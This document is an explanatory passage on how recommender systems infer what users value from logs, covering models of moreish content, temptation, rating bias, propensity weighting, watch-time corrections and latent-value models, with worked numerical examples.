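Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several kinds of extra evidence. One is a satisfaction survey after each session, which the platform can compare with how long the session lasted. On the documentary feed, each item adds 1 to the user's utility, so longer sessions get higher ratings. On the clip feed, the average rating is the same at every length. Since p equals q there, a session of t items contains (t + 1)/2 wanted items on average. Each is worth 2, and the whole session costs t, which leaves

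2 × (t + 1)/2 − t = 1

A few thousand answers could therefore show a difference that might not be visible in millions of session lengths. As sessions got longer, satisfaction would eventually fall if p were greater than q, and rise if q were greater. This assumes that the answers at least approximately measure what system 2 got from the session.

The platform can also ask people how long they want to stay. If users say 5 items and the log records 9, the gap of 4 is the expected number of unwanted items, p/(1 − p), so p = 0.8. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against trying to minimise this gap, because someone who never opens the app also has no unwanted viewing. On the dial that raised moreishness and value together, the best setting for the user included one unwanted item per session.

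Who visits is also informative, because people have different things to do with their time. Someone whose alternative is worth 1.5 per item would expect a utility of −3.5 from the clip feed and 4.5 from the documentary feed, so she would visit only the documentary feed. If a change lengthens sessions but fewer people visit, the platform has reason to suspect moreishness. Later statistical models use the same idea to estimate value from return visits.

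Changes to the interface can also serve as tests. The paper shows that when a feed mixes several sources of content at random, its p, q and v are the weighted averages of the sources' p, q and v. It treats a reminder to take a break as another kind of item, with low moreishness, low value and high span. Suppose a break has p = 0, v = 0 and q = 1, and the platform makes one item in ten a break. On the clip feed, the average session shrinks from 9 items to 8.1, counting the breaks, and utility rises from 1 to 1.9. On a feed with the same span and value but no moreishness, the breaks lower utility from 5 to 4.4. So the same feature helps some users and mildly annoys others, depending on the content around it.

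If many people leave right after a break, that suggests system 1 was keeping them there. Autoplay, unlike a break, gives system 2 fewer chances to intervene. If turning it on lengthens viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that such inferences depend on the designer's intuition about how a break or autoplay affects people, and that this intuition can't come from behavioural data.

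The model also covers sites where a user picks the next video from several thumbnails. More thumbnails give system 2 better options, but each one may also tempt system 1. If each has a 20% chance of tempting it, the chance that at least one of five does is 67%. A platform that chooses the number of thumbnails by session length will therefore tend to show too many. But a user who is wary of getting hooked may become pickier about staying when she has more options, and the paper includes a case where the user would be better off with more thumbnails than the number that maximises session length.

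### What the model takes for granted

Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones, which is the model's most contestable assumption. System 1's enjoyment affects how long she stays but does not count towards her welfare. If each unwanted clip gave her relaxation worth 1, that would make up for the time it took, and the clip feed would be worth 5 to her instead of 1, but the log would be identical. The woman who wants an hour of comedy before sleep might well say that system 1's preferences are her actual ones.

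*Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2024) treats the user as a single self. Each item has an enrichment, which is what the user really wants to maximise, and a temptation, which is its immediate pull. The user picks the item with the highest weighted sum of the two. The model is about which item the user chooses, not how long they stay, and it fits sites like Netflix and YouTube better than feeds where people take in each post almost instantly.

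Suppose that she gives enrichment a weight of 0.4 and temptation 0.6, and that another app on her phone is always available (all the numbers are invented):

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-sea documentary | 10 | 2 | 5.2 |
| Lively nature film | 7 | 6 | 6.4 |
| Comedy clip | 4 | 9 | 7.0 |
| The other app | 1 | 9 | 5.8 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, she goes to the other app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends only the nature film, she watches it and gets 7. If it adds the comedy clip, she watches that instead and gets 4. The best recommendation is therefore the nature film alone, although the documentary is more enriching and the comedy clip is more tempting. A longer list can make her worse off. One of the three researchers once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD from Netflix, returned it unwatched four months later,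 and then saw it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

Anwar and colleagues say that enrichment could be a stated preference, a long-term benefit or some other value. This makes the model more flexible, but someone still has to choose among these before estimating anything. Temptation adds nothing to the total. They also assume that ratings reflect enrichment more than choices do, because people reflect when they rate. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, though a milder one than treating system 2's preferences as the user's true ones.

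Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that users foresee their own behaviour. A user doesn't need to know p, q and v, but she does need an accurate estimate of what a visit will be worth. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports experimental evidence that people are partly unaware of their self-control problems, which casts doubt on this assumption. Suppose that p is 0.9 but the user believes it is 0.5, with the other numbers as before. She expects a utility of 4, but on average she stays for 14 items and gets a utility of −4. If she never corrects her estimate, she keeps coming back. The sudden exit at p = 5/6 then disappears, and her visits no longer show that she benefits from them, so counting visitors becomes a weaker test of a feed's value.

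Finally, the model treats items as independent draws from a fixed pool, so p stays the same throughout a session. Kleinberg and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that even an overlong session uses up little of a platform's content. But real feeds respond to what a user has just done. If she lingers on comedy, the next items may be more moreish than the last, which would make the unwanted part of her session longer than the formula predicts. The model also assumes that her tastes don't change, although Allcott and colleagues found that social media is habit-forming.

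The basic model's assumption that a user's interest ends all at once seems to matter less. The paper also analyses a version in which each item is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. The user then plans to leave after a certain number of items, but system 1 may again keep her longer. Behaviour is broadly similar, except that she plans to leave earlier when content is more moreish. As p rises, average session length increases, drops abruptly when she plans to leave one item earlier, and then increases again.

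### How far ahead a user must plan

In this model, a user who dislikes how the feed affects her can only stay away. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks whether she could train the feed instead. In Shirali's model, the algorithm maximises engagement. System 2 decides whether to engage with each recommendation, and system 1 determines for how long. Users differ in their tastes, and the algorithm updates its estimate of a user's type each time she engages or declines.

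Suppose a clip holds everyone for 10 minutes and a documentary for 4. Most users enjoy the clips more, but one user gets a reward of 5 from a documentary and 4 from a clip. If she accepts everything, an algorithm that maximizes watch time will show her only clips. To be shown documentaries, she has to accept fewer than 40% of the clips, so that the average watch time per clip shown falls below 4 minutes. Each time she refuses a clip, she loses the reward of 4 she would have got from watching it.

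Whether this is worthwhile depends on how far ahead she looks. Let γ be the weight she gives to the next recommendation relative to the present one. Accepting clips indefinitely is worth 4/(1 − γ). Refusing one earns her nothing now, but it reveals her type and brings documentaries from then on, which is worth 5γ/(1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.8. Shirali expresses this as an effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account. For a documentary reward of D and a clip reward of C, she needs

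horizon > D/(D − C)

In the example, the user needs to look 5 recommendations ahead. If the clip were worth 4.5 to her, she would need to look 10 ahead, and if it were worth 1, only 1.25. A user whose horizon is shorter than she needs accepts every clip, and her losses grow for as long as she uses the service. A user with a longer horizon loses a fixed amount at the start and then gets what she prefers. The required horizon is longest when the two items are almost equally good for her, so the users who find it hardest to steer the algorithm also lose the least from each clip.

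This burden falls on people with minority tastes. If enough users share her preference for documentaries, she only has to be willing to decline clips. The algorithm then starts with documentaries, so she never has to refuse anything. The same person can be in the majority at one time of day and the minority at another. Shirali gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. In the evening, the music she wants is also the service's most engaging choice.

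Suppose that she can press a "not interested" button, that doing so lowers her payoff by 0.1, and that the algorithm takes it into account. She can then show what she wants without refusing every clip. She can still watch just under 40% of them, which gives her about 0.4 × 4 − 0.1 = 1.5 in that round instead of nothing, and the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. Pressing the button must lower her payoff somewhat, or at least be something that clip lovers would not bother to do, because otherwise the algorithm could infer little about her type from it. That loss must also be smaller than the 1.6 she gets from the clips she still watches, or the horizon won't shorten.

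Shirali's results are purely theoretical. They assume that users know what each item is worth to them, that the algorithm knows how each type of user behaves, and that system 2 gets to make a decision before every item, which may not be true of an autoplaying feed. A person who underestimates her own impulsiveness may also see no need to train the algorithm. Still, Shirali cites laboratory and online experiments in which users do adjust their behaviour to shape later recommendations. This behaviour makes their logs harder to interpret, since a user may skip a clip she would have enjoyed because she doesn't want ten more like it.

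## Estimates from ratings, clicks and viewing time

Most methods for estimating preferences from logs do not account for temptation or strategic skipping. They treat the log as a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a rating, click or viewing time in a few of the cells. They then estimate what the other cells would contain. Marlin, Zemel and colleagues report in *Recommender Systems* (2011) that data sets of film and music ratings typically fill only 1% to 5% of the table.

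### A vector for each user and each item

Matrix factorisation, the classic method, gives each user and each item a short list of numbers, called a vector. To predict a response, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

predicted response = xᵤ · yᵢ

where xᵤ is the user's vector and yᵢ is the item's. Suppose the vectors have two entries, which happen to correspond to comedy and nature. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.3) and a clip with the vector (0.8, 0.1) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.75. A documentary with the vector (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.36, so the system recommends the clip.

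Nobody labels the entries. The system picks whatever numbers best reproduce the ratings it already has, by minimising

Σ (rᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖²)

where rᵤᵢ is the rating that user u gave item i and the first sum covers known ratings only. The λ term penalises large entries, which keeps the model from fitting accidents in the data. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, credited the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, with showing that this approach beats nearest-neighbour techniques, which average the ratings of similar users or items. Large platforms have since moved to neural networks with many more inputs, but they still have to decide what a blank cell means.

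Ignoring the blanks is workable with ratings, because people give low ratings as well as high ones, but viewing records contain no equivalent of a low rating. Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008) faced this problem in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, when they built a recommender for television shows from viewing habits alone. A model fitted only to the shows people watched could predict that everyone likes everything and make almost no errors, so they also assigned values to the shows people hadn't watched.

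In their version, rᵤᵢ is the number of times the user watched the show in full, so 0.7 means that she watched 70% of it and 2 means that she watched it twice. They turn this number into a preference and a confidence:

pᵤᵢ = 1 if rᵤᵢ > 0, and 0 if rᵤᵢ = 0

cᵤᵢ = 1 + αrᵤᵢ

The model then minimises

Σ cᵤᵢ(pᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖²)

with the first sum now covering every pair of user and show. Hu and colleagues got good results with α = 40. An error on a show that the user watched twice then counts 81 times as much as the same error on a show she never watched. More viewing makes the model surer that she likes the show, but does not mean that she likes it more. Hu and colleagues point out that someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely quite likes every week. A single viewing may also be an accident, since she may have stayed on the channel after the previous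 show or fallen asleep.

An unwatched show counts as weak evidence that the user doesn't want it. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that she may not know about it or may be unable to watch it, which is why the confidence is only 1. But the blanks vastly outnumber the viewings, and their weight adds up. Suppose that the model has to make one prediction for a group of similar viewers. If 10% of them watched a show once, the best prediction, ignoring the λ term, is

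(0.10 × 41) / (0.10 × 41 + 0.90 × 1) = 0.82

If only 1% of them came across the show, the prediction is 0.29, even if everyone who came across it loved it. Without data on who came across a show, the model can't distinguish an obscure show from an unpopular one.

### Chosen songs and random songs

Missing ratings would matter less if the reason they were missing were unrelated to what the user would have given. Statisticians call ratings missing at random if, given the observed ratings, the chance that a rating is missing doesn't depend on its value.

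Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2007), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested this on LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. In August and September 2006, listeners who followed a link in the player rated ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000, with a 30-second extract of each. The researchers compared these ratings with those that listeners had already chosen to give songs in the pool, using 5,400 listeners who had at least ten such earlier ratings. Ratings of four and five stars were far rarer for the random songs than for the songs listeners had chosen to rate.

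Part of the difference arises because the service played songs it predicted people would like. But listeners also chose which songs to rate. In a survey, 94% said they "very often" rated songs they loved, and 78% said the same of songs they hated, but only 37% did of songs they felt neutral about. The 2011 paper attributes this pattern to the service's design, in which rating a song was the only way to influence what came next. A service that gave people other controls would probably have a different pattern of missing ratings, so a correction that works for one service may not work for another.

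The survey setting doesn't seem to explain the gap. The participants were volunteers judging short extracts on a survey page, which could have made them harsher, but in about 1,700 cases someone rated the same song both there and in ordinary listening, and the two ratings agreed well.

Testing a model on logged ratings also fails to reveal the effects of this kind of selection. Marlin and colleagues imagine a service on which people only ever give five stars. A model trained on those ratings predicts five stars for everything and makes no errors on ratings held back from the same log, even though every unrated item might deserve one star. Real data can come fairly close to this, since about 90% of ratings on YouTube at the time were the maximum.

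Marlin and Zemel (2009), in *Collaborative Prediction and Ranking with Non-Random Missing Data*, showed that this can change which model looks best. They trained several models on songs people had chosen to rate, then tested each on held-back chosen songs and on the random songs. On the random songs, models that estimated how a listener's opinion of a song affects her chance of rating it predicted ratings significantly better than models that didn't, including matrix factorisation. On the chosen songs, a plain clustering model beat the models that made this estimate. A company that tested models only on its own log would have picked the clustering model, even though its listeners needed recommendations from the songs they hadn't rated.

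### Weighting responses by their propensity

In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) used inverse propensity weighting, a correction from causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of treatments. They compare showing someone a film to giving a patient a drug, since in both cases we see the outcome only for people who got the treatment. The correction uses each response's propensity, which is the probability of observing it.

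Let Y be the rating that each of N people would give a film. Let O be 1 if the person rates it and 0 if she doesn't, and let P be her propensity. The weighted mean is

(1/N) Σ (O × Y / P)

O equals P on average, so O/P averages 1 and the estimate's expected value is (1/N) Σ Y, the true mean. The proof holds only if every P is above zero.

Suppose that fifty fans would rate a film 5 and fifty other viewers would rate it 2, and that the fans are more likely to bother:

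| | Fans | Others |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 50 |
| Rating each would give | 5 | 2 |
| Propensity | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Expected number of ratings | 20 | 5 |
| Weight of each rating (1/P) | 2.5 | 10 |

The true mean is 3.5. The raw mean of the 25 ratings is

(20 × 5 + 5 × 2) / 25 = 4.4

and the weighted mean is

(20 × 5 × 2.5 + 5 × 2 × 10) / 100 = 3.5

The weights work because each rating from a fan stands for 2.5 people and each rating from the others stands for 10.

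If the platform wrongly assumes that everyone is equally likely to rate the film, it uses a propensity of 25/100 = 0.25 for all of them. Every rating then has a weight of 4, and the answer returns to 4.4:

(20 × 5 × 4 + 5 × 2 × 4) / 100 = 4.4

Partly correcting the propensities can also make the estimate overshoot. If the platform uses 0.4 for the fans but 0.2 for the others, the estimate drops to 3.0, because the weights add up to only 75 people instead of 100. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people gives 4.0, which is between the raw mean and the true mean.

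Even correct weights give 3.5 only on average. With 100 people, chance variation in who rates the film would typically put the weighted mean off by about 0.6. Dividing by the total of the weights reduces this error to roughly 0.35 but introduces a small bias.

To train a recommender, Schnabel and colleagues divide each squared error in matrix factorisation by the rating's propensity, the probability that it was observed. If all propensities are equal, this is ordinary matrix factorisation. To test the weights, they artificially completed a table of film ratings, then hid about 95% of it, hiding low ratings more often. One set of predictions gave five stars to some one-star films, and another gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set's true average error was 0.102 stars and the second's was 0.026, but the unweighted estimates were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions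 looked much better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors.

They also compared weighted and ordinary matrix factorisation on real ratings, testing both on randomly chosen items. Weighting cut the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99 on the Yahoo songs, but only from 1.20 to 1.09 in a simulated coat shop with 290 paid participants. *Going Beyond Popularity and Positivity Bias* (2024) describes such methods as widely used, and researchers have applied the same idea to surveys that only some users answer.

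### Where the propensities come from

The log alone doesn't determine the propensities in the film example. Getting 20 ratings of five and 5 ratings of two from 100 people would be just as likely if everyone had a propensity of 0.25 and the true mean were 4.4. This is another failure of identification, so a longer log would not help.

A small random sample would. Suppose that the platform asks a few randomly chosen viewers to rate the film and learns that half of all viewers would give it a 5. It already knows that 25% of viewers rate the film and that 80% of their ratings are fives. By Bayes' rule, the propensity of someone who would give it a 5 is

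0.80 × 0.25 / 0.50 = 0.4

Schnabel and colleagues did this for the Yahoo songs, using 5% of the random ratings. For the coats, they predicted each propensity from recorded facts such as the participant's age and whether the shop promoted the coat. That approach needs no random sample, but it assumes that nothing unrecorded, such as a friend's advice, affects both what people rate and how they rate it.

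Their simulations suggest that rough propensities are better than none, because weighting never did worse than the raw average, even when they estimated the propensities from very little data. But they made the chance of seeing a rating depend only on its value, exactly as their estimator assumed. Real selection is more complicated, so the simulations are better evidence that the method works with small samples than that it works with wrong assumptions about why people rate things.

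When the software, rather than the user, decides what appears, a platform can in principle record the probability with which it showed each item. But the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) says that the older recommendation pipeline at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, is too complex for its engineers to obtain these probabilities. For items from that pipeline, they substitute the new model's own probability, which amounts to making no correction. A more basic problem arises when a system always shows its highest-scoring items. Every other item then has a propensity of zero, and no weight can make up for responses that never occur. Showing some items at random would solve this, but users would see some poor recommendations.

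### Ratings that change when repeated

A complete table of ratings would still contain noise, because people don't always give the same item the same rating. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this in *I Like It... I Like It Not* by having people rate the same films more than once and comparing the ratings. They were concerned that researchers treat ratings as the truth about a person's taste when part of each rating is noise. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) reports a similar experiment with film trailers. Only 35% of people gave a trailer the same rating every time, about half used two different ratings, and 15% used three or more.

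This inconsistency limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose a viewer is equally likely to give a film 3 or 4 stars whenever someone asks. The best prediction is 3.5, which is always off by 0.5. If a rating is a stable opinion plus independent noise with standard deviation s, then even a prediction equal to that opinion would have a typical error of s. Two ratings of the same film by the same person typically differ by s√2, so a platform can estimate the limit by dividing the typical difference by √2, or about 1.41. For this viewer, the typical difference is 0.71, which again gives 0.5.

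Researchers call this limit the magic barrier. A recommender whose error is close to it has little room to improve on that measure, and a small difference in error between two recommenders may be due to luck. If the viewer in the example happens to answer 4, a system that predicted 4 looks perfect and one that predicted 3 looks off by one star. If she had answered 3, the results would be reversed.

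Averaging several ratings from the same person reduces only the error that varies independently between occasions. If someone always rates documentaries highly because she likes to think of herself as a person who watches them, averaging will not remove that bias. Consistent ratings are therefore evidence of a stable answer, which may still be inaccurate.

### Clicks and position

People click more on whatever they see first. A simple model of this splits a click into two steps:

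chance of a click = chance that the user looks at the position × chance that she clicks if she looks

Suppose users look at the top position 80% of the time and the fifth position 20% of the time. A comedy clip at the top gets clicks from 8% of users, and a documentary in fifth place gets clicks from 3%. Among people who looked, the click rates are 0.08/0.80 = 10% for the clip and 0.03/0.20 = 15% for the documentary. This calculation is inverse propensity weighting again, with the chance of looking as the propensity.

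The platform can't see who looked, but it can swap items at random between the top and fifth place. If the same items get four times as many clicks at the top, users are four times as likely to look there. The swaps don't show whether the chances are 80% and 20% or 40% and 10%, but the items rank in the same order either way. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) describes ways to estimate these chances from ordinary clicks, such as a cascade model, which assumes that people read down the list from the top until they click.

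Dividing clicks by the chance of looking still overestimates how much people want the top item if they click it because they trust the app's ordering. The correction accounts for position's effect on whether people look, but not for its effect on what they do afterwards. Goldin and Reck's method has the same problem. Position matters less on a video app that plays one item at a time, because nobody can overlook the item on the screen.

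### Viewing time and length

On video apps the main signal is viewing time, which depends heavily on the length of the video. If someone watches a ten-second clip to the end but gives up on a five-minute video after one minute, the app records 10 seconds for the clip and 60 seconds for the longer video, so raw viewing time favours the video she abandoned. Dividing by length gives 100% for the clip and 20% for the longer video. But this favours short videos in general, since finishing ten seconds takes much less interest than finishing five minutes.

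Researchers have regularly published corrections, and *DADF* (2026), a recent one, cites work on viewing time from every year between 2022 and 2025. One approach treats the length of the video as a cut-off on viewing time. A person who finished the ten-second clip might have watched for another 40 seconds if the clip had been longer, so the method tries to estimate how long their interest would have lasted.

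Kuaishou uses a simpler correction, described in the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*. The system groups the videos in a user's history by length, with wider groups for longer videos, and compares the latest viewing time with the user's others in the same group. A video watched for at least as long as 18 of 20 similar ones scores 0.9. The top quarter of scores in each batch of training data count as successes (+1), videos with explicit negative feedback such as a "dislike" count as failures (−1), and the system ignores the rest.

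This makes a twenty-second clip and a ten-minute video comparable, but discards some evidence of the user's tastes. If she usually abandons long videos after ten seconds, one that she watches for 40 seconds will score near the top of its group. The system will treat it as a success, even though she may prefer short videos. Viewing times can't determine whether length is a distortion to remove or something people have preferences about, so the choice requires judgment.

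### What large platforms train on now

Kuaishou's engineers give two reasons for basing the reward on viewing time. Viewing time is available for nearly every video, whereas likes and comments are sparse, and it correlates closely with the company's most important metrics, time spent in the app and how long users keep coming back over seven days. Neither reason directly concerns what users want. The earlier *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) tested a learned score as the reward instead, on Kuaishou and a lighter version of the app. This raised viewing time by 0.21% and time in the app by 0.26% on Kuaishou, and by 0.71% and 0.22% on the lighter version. The report presents these gains as a sign of a better experience for users, but in Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model, making content more moreish would produce the same gains.

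Academic work on the same platform's data sometimes makes a similar assumption. *Balancing Interpretability and Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a video one point each for a click, a long view, a like, a comment, a follow and a share, and subtracts one if the user marks it as hated. The total, from −1 to 6, is supposed to represent "overall user satisfaction". This measure counts a comment the same as a click, which is as open to dispute as X's weights for replies and likes.

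*Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google engineers, takes a more cautious approach. It describes a model for YouTube Shorts that trains on viewing time, completion, likes, shares, negative feedback and survey-style responses. The model treats all of these as imperfect measurements of a hidden variable, the user's preference.

To correct for length, the engineers split each prediction into a baseline and an advantage. The baseline uses only the video's length, the user's general habits and the context of the session. If the baseline gives a 50% chance that the user will finish a video and the full model gives 73%, the advantage is the difference, which is about 1 on a log-odds scale. The ranking uses the part of the model that produces the advantage, so a video gets little credit for being short or for reaching someone who finishes everything. The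 engineers train the baseline separately so that the rest of the model learns only what the baseline can't predict. Instagram's extra term for responses above the usual level follows much the same logic.

The new model was slightly better than the system it replaced at predicting which long videos people would finish, and slightly worse for videos under a minute. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the bias towards short videos has disappeared. They may be right, but a model that was simply worse at judging short videos would produce the same figures. Prediction accuracy can't distinguish the two explanations because the completion records themselves favour short videos. Their live experiment is better evidence. In it, the new model raised YouTube's primary measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67% without harming the other metrics that the engineers monitored. This result is evidence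 of what viewers want only to the extent that the measure captures enjoyment.

### What a perfect correction would leave out

Suppose all of these corrections worked perfectly for the woman who watches comedy clips in bed. The platform could predict how she would respond to every video it never showed her, regardless of position or length, and how she would rate each one on an average day. It would also correctly predict that at 12:40 she would watch the next clip to the end. She would still wake up wishing she had stopped at midnight, because the corrections only make the platform better at predicting her response, and she regrets responding that way.

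## Statistical models that separate value from engagement

To go beyond predicting responses, some researchers treat an item's value to the user as a latent variable, a hidden quantity that they estimate from the behaviours in the log. Psychologists measure intelligence in the same way, using test answers that each give imperfect evidence of it. Many hidden quantities could fit the same log, so the model needs something that links the latent variable to value rather than to, say, excitement. Milli and colleagues use clicks on a button for this, and *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) uses return visits.

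### An anchor for value

Milli and colleagues built their model at Twitter from three days of data on notifications, such as those telling a user that people she follows have liked a post. Each notification either had value for the user (V = 1) or did not (V = 0). The log records whether she clicked it, liked the post, replied and so on. The model estimates the probability that V = 1 given everything she did, and a platform could optimise for that probability instead of a weighted sum of behaviours.

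To connect V to the log, designers choose an anchor, a behaviour whose relation to value they assume in advance. Twitter users could choose "See less often" on a notification, and Milli and colleagues assumed that nobody did this to a notification they valued. If A = 1 means that the user chose this option, then P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. They warn that a like is less clear as a positive anchor, because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

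Estimating the value of a like from the anchor requires an independence assumption. The simplest version is that, among worthless notifications, users who press the button are as likely to like the post as users who don't. The notifications that led to a press then serve as a random sample of all worthless notifications.

Suppose that Twitter sends 100,000 notifications and that half of them are worthless, which is the share Milli and colleagues assumed. (The other numbers are invented.) Users press the button on 1,000. All of these are among the 50,000 worthless ones, so each press stands for 50 worthless notifications. Users like 2,000 of the posts, and 10 of those likes come with a press. About 10 × 50 = 500 likes therefore went to worthless notifications, so

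P(V = 1 | like) = 1 − 500/2,000 = 0.75

For any behaviour B, the same reasoning gives

P(V = 1 | B = 1) = 1 − P(V = 0) × P(B = 1 | A = 1) / P(B = 1)

The fraction compares how common the behaviour is among pressed notifications with how common it is overall. A different guess about the share of worthless notifications would change every value but not the order of the behaviours.

The assumption fails badly for clicks. Suppose users click 20,000 notifications and 600 of the 1,000 presses follow a click. Scaling up gives 30,000 clicks on worthless notifications, more than the 20,000 total, and an impossible probability of −0.5. This happens because people often click a notification to find out what it is and only then ask to see fewer. Milli and colleagues' first model, which treated all behaviours as independent once V is known, gave negative values for eight of thirteen behaviours.

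In Milli and colleagues' final model, clicking or opening a notification can affect whether a user presses the button. They assume that once we know whether she valued the notification, and whether she saw it in the app, clicked it or opened it from her phone's home screen, the rest of her behaviour doesn't help predict whether she will press the button. But they can then no longer use the button to estimate how often people click worthless notifications. They estimate this instead from a set of notifications that Twitter had sent at random, and assume that all of them were worthless.

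In the example, suppose users click 14% of the random notifications. They then also click 14% of the 50,000 worthless ones, which gives 7,000 clicks. The other 13,000 clicks went to notifications with value, so a click is worth 13,000/20,000 = 0.65. Since the 7,000 worthless clicks led to 600 presses, each press after a click stands for about 12 notifications instead of 50. Users must click before they can like, so the 10 likes that came with a press represent about 117 likes of worthless notifications, and the value of a like rises to 0.94.

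The estimated value of a click therefore depends on the comparison with random notifications, not on the button. If 20% of the random notifications had value, the same click rates would give a click a value of 0.75. Milli and colleagues call this step a heuristic and warn that an algorithm tuned for clicks may get more of them for reasons unrelated to value.

The Twitter data gave the following probabilities that a user valued a notification. With no information about her behaviour, the probability is 0.5.

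| Behaviour | First model (all behaviours independent) | Second model (some behaviours require others) | Final model (clicks and opens also affect the button) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | −1.19 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Following a link | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.84 |
| Reply | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Like | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweet | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Staying more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
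| Quoting the post | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the final model, a reply is slightly weaker evidence of value than a like, whereas X's 2023 weights counted a reply far more heavily. The model also captures combinations that a weighted sum would miss. A long stay in the app is strong evidence of value if the user opened the notification from her home screen (0.91), but much weaker evidence if she was already in the app when she clicked it (0.64), since the notification probably wasn't why she stayed.

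These figures are hard to check. Milli and colleagues report no engagement results, because they expect a good measure of value to differ from engagement. They judge the model by whether it ranks behaviours sensibly, such as likes above clicks. But they added the link between clicks and the button because an earlier version gave implausible values, so the plausible values that followed are only weak evidence for the model.

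Some of the values also look too high. Quoting a post gets 1.00 in every version, which implies that almost nobody in the data both quoted a post and pressed the button. People often quote a post to mock it, though, and someone who enjoys doing that has no reason to ask for fewer such posts.

### Return visits as evidence of value

Agarwal and colleagues infer what a user values from when she comes back. In the two-system model of Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, system 1 can prolong a session, but system 2 decides whether to start one. Agarwal and colleagues also think the decision to return is more likely to be deliberate, but they change the model in two ways. Visits can become more or less frequent instead of stopping suddenly, and system 1 can also bring a user back. They argue that the urge to return after a session of merely moreish content soon fades, whereas a useful session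 gives her a longer-lasting reason to return.

They describe her visits with a self-exciting point process, also known as a Hawkes process. A point process is a model of events that occur at irregular times. In a self-exciting one, each event makes further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake does with its aftershocks. The rate of visits at time t is

λ(t) = μ + Σ [a₁β₁e^(−β₁(t − s)) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂(t − s))]

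where the sum covers every past visit and s is the time of that visit. The base rate μ is how often she would visit regardless of past sessions. For each past session, a₁ is the expected number of extra visits it triggers through impulse, and a₂ is the number it triggers through value. The decay rates β₁ and β₂ determine how quickly these effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

Both a₁ and a₂ depend on the items the user saw in the session. The model gives each user one vector for what she finds moreish and another for what she values, and multiplies each by the average vector of the session's items, much as matrix factorisation does.

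Suppose that time is in days, μ = 0.3, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. A session of comedy clips has a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and a session of documentaries has the reverse. The rate of visits per day is then:

| Time since the session | After clips | After documentaries |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| Half a day | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| One day | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Two days | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Each session directly triggers an average of 0.5 extra visits, so a platform couldn't tell the sessions apart by counting returns alone. It would also need the timing of the returns, which come sooner after clips.

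Agarwal and colleagues prove that a user's visit times and the items she saw identify her two vectors, the decay rates, and μ. This requires that the two effects fade at different rates, that her sessions are varied enough to reveal all her tastes, and that the platform already knows the items' vectors. It also requires a short period in which she would see the same items whenever she arrived. With enough data, maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed visits most probable, converges to the true values.

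A further condition is that the items in a session don't depend on when the user visited before. This is hard to meet because a recommender that learns from each visit changes what it shows on the next.

The theorem identifies one influence that fades quickly and another that fades slowly. Calling the slow influence "value" is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and no record of visits could test it.

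The experiments don't test it either, because they use simulated users who behave exactly as the model assumes. The estimates improved with more data. The method couldn't separate the user's two vectors when the two influences faded at the same rate, but it separated them well once one faded four times as fast as the other.

In the simulation, ranking items by estimated value gave users the highest possible utility. Ranking by engagement, modeled as the sum of value and moreishness, gave them roughly half as much when the two conflicted even slightly. It also did badly when few available items were valuable. These results show how much the method could help if the model were true.

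The method may also need an impractical amount of data. The experiment on decay rates used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each, or about a million sessions, for a single simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would take 280 years to produce that many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from users who behave alike, which would help if their tastes are also similar.

### Early signs of retention at Pinterest

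Platforms also have commercial reasons to want users to return, and some now train their recommenders on early signs that a user will come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Pinterest uses in its home feed, search, related posts and notifications.

They first looked for behaviour on a single day that preceded a lasting change. They took users who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would become active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of them did. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, ranked a user who became active above one who didn't 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

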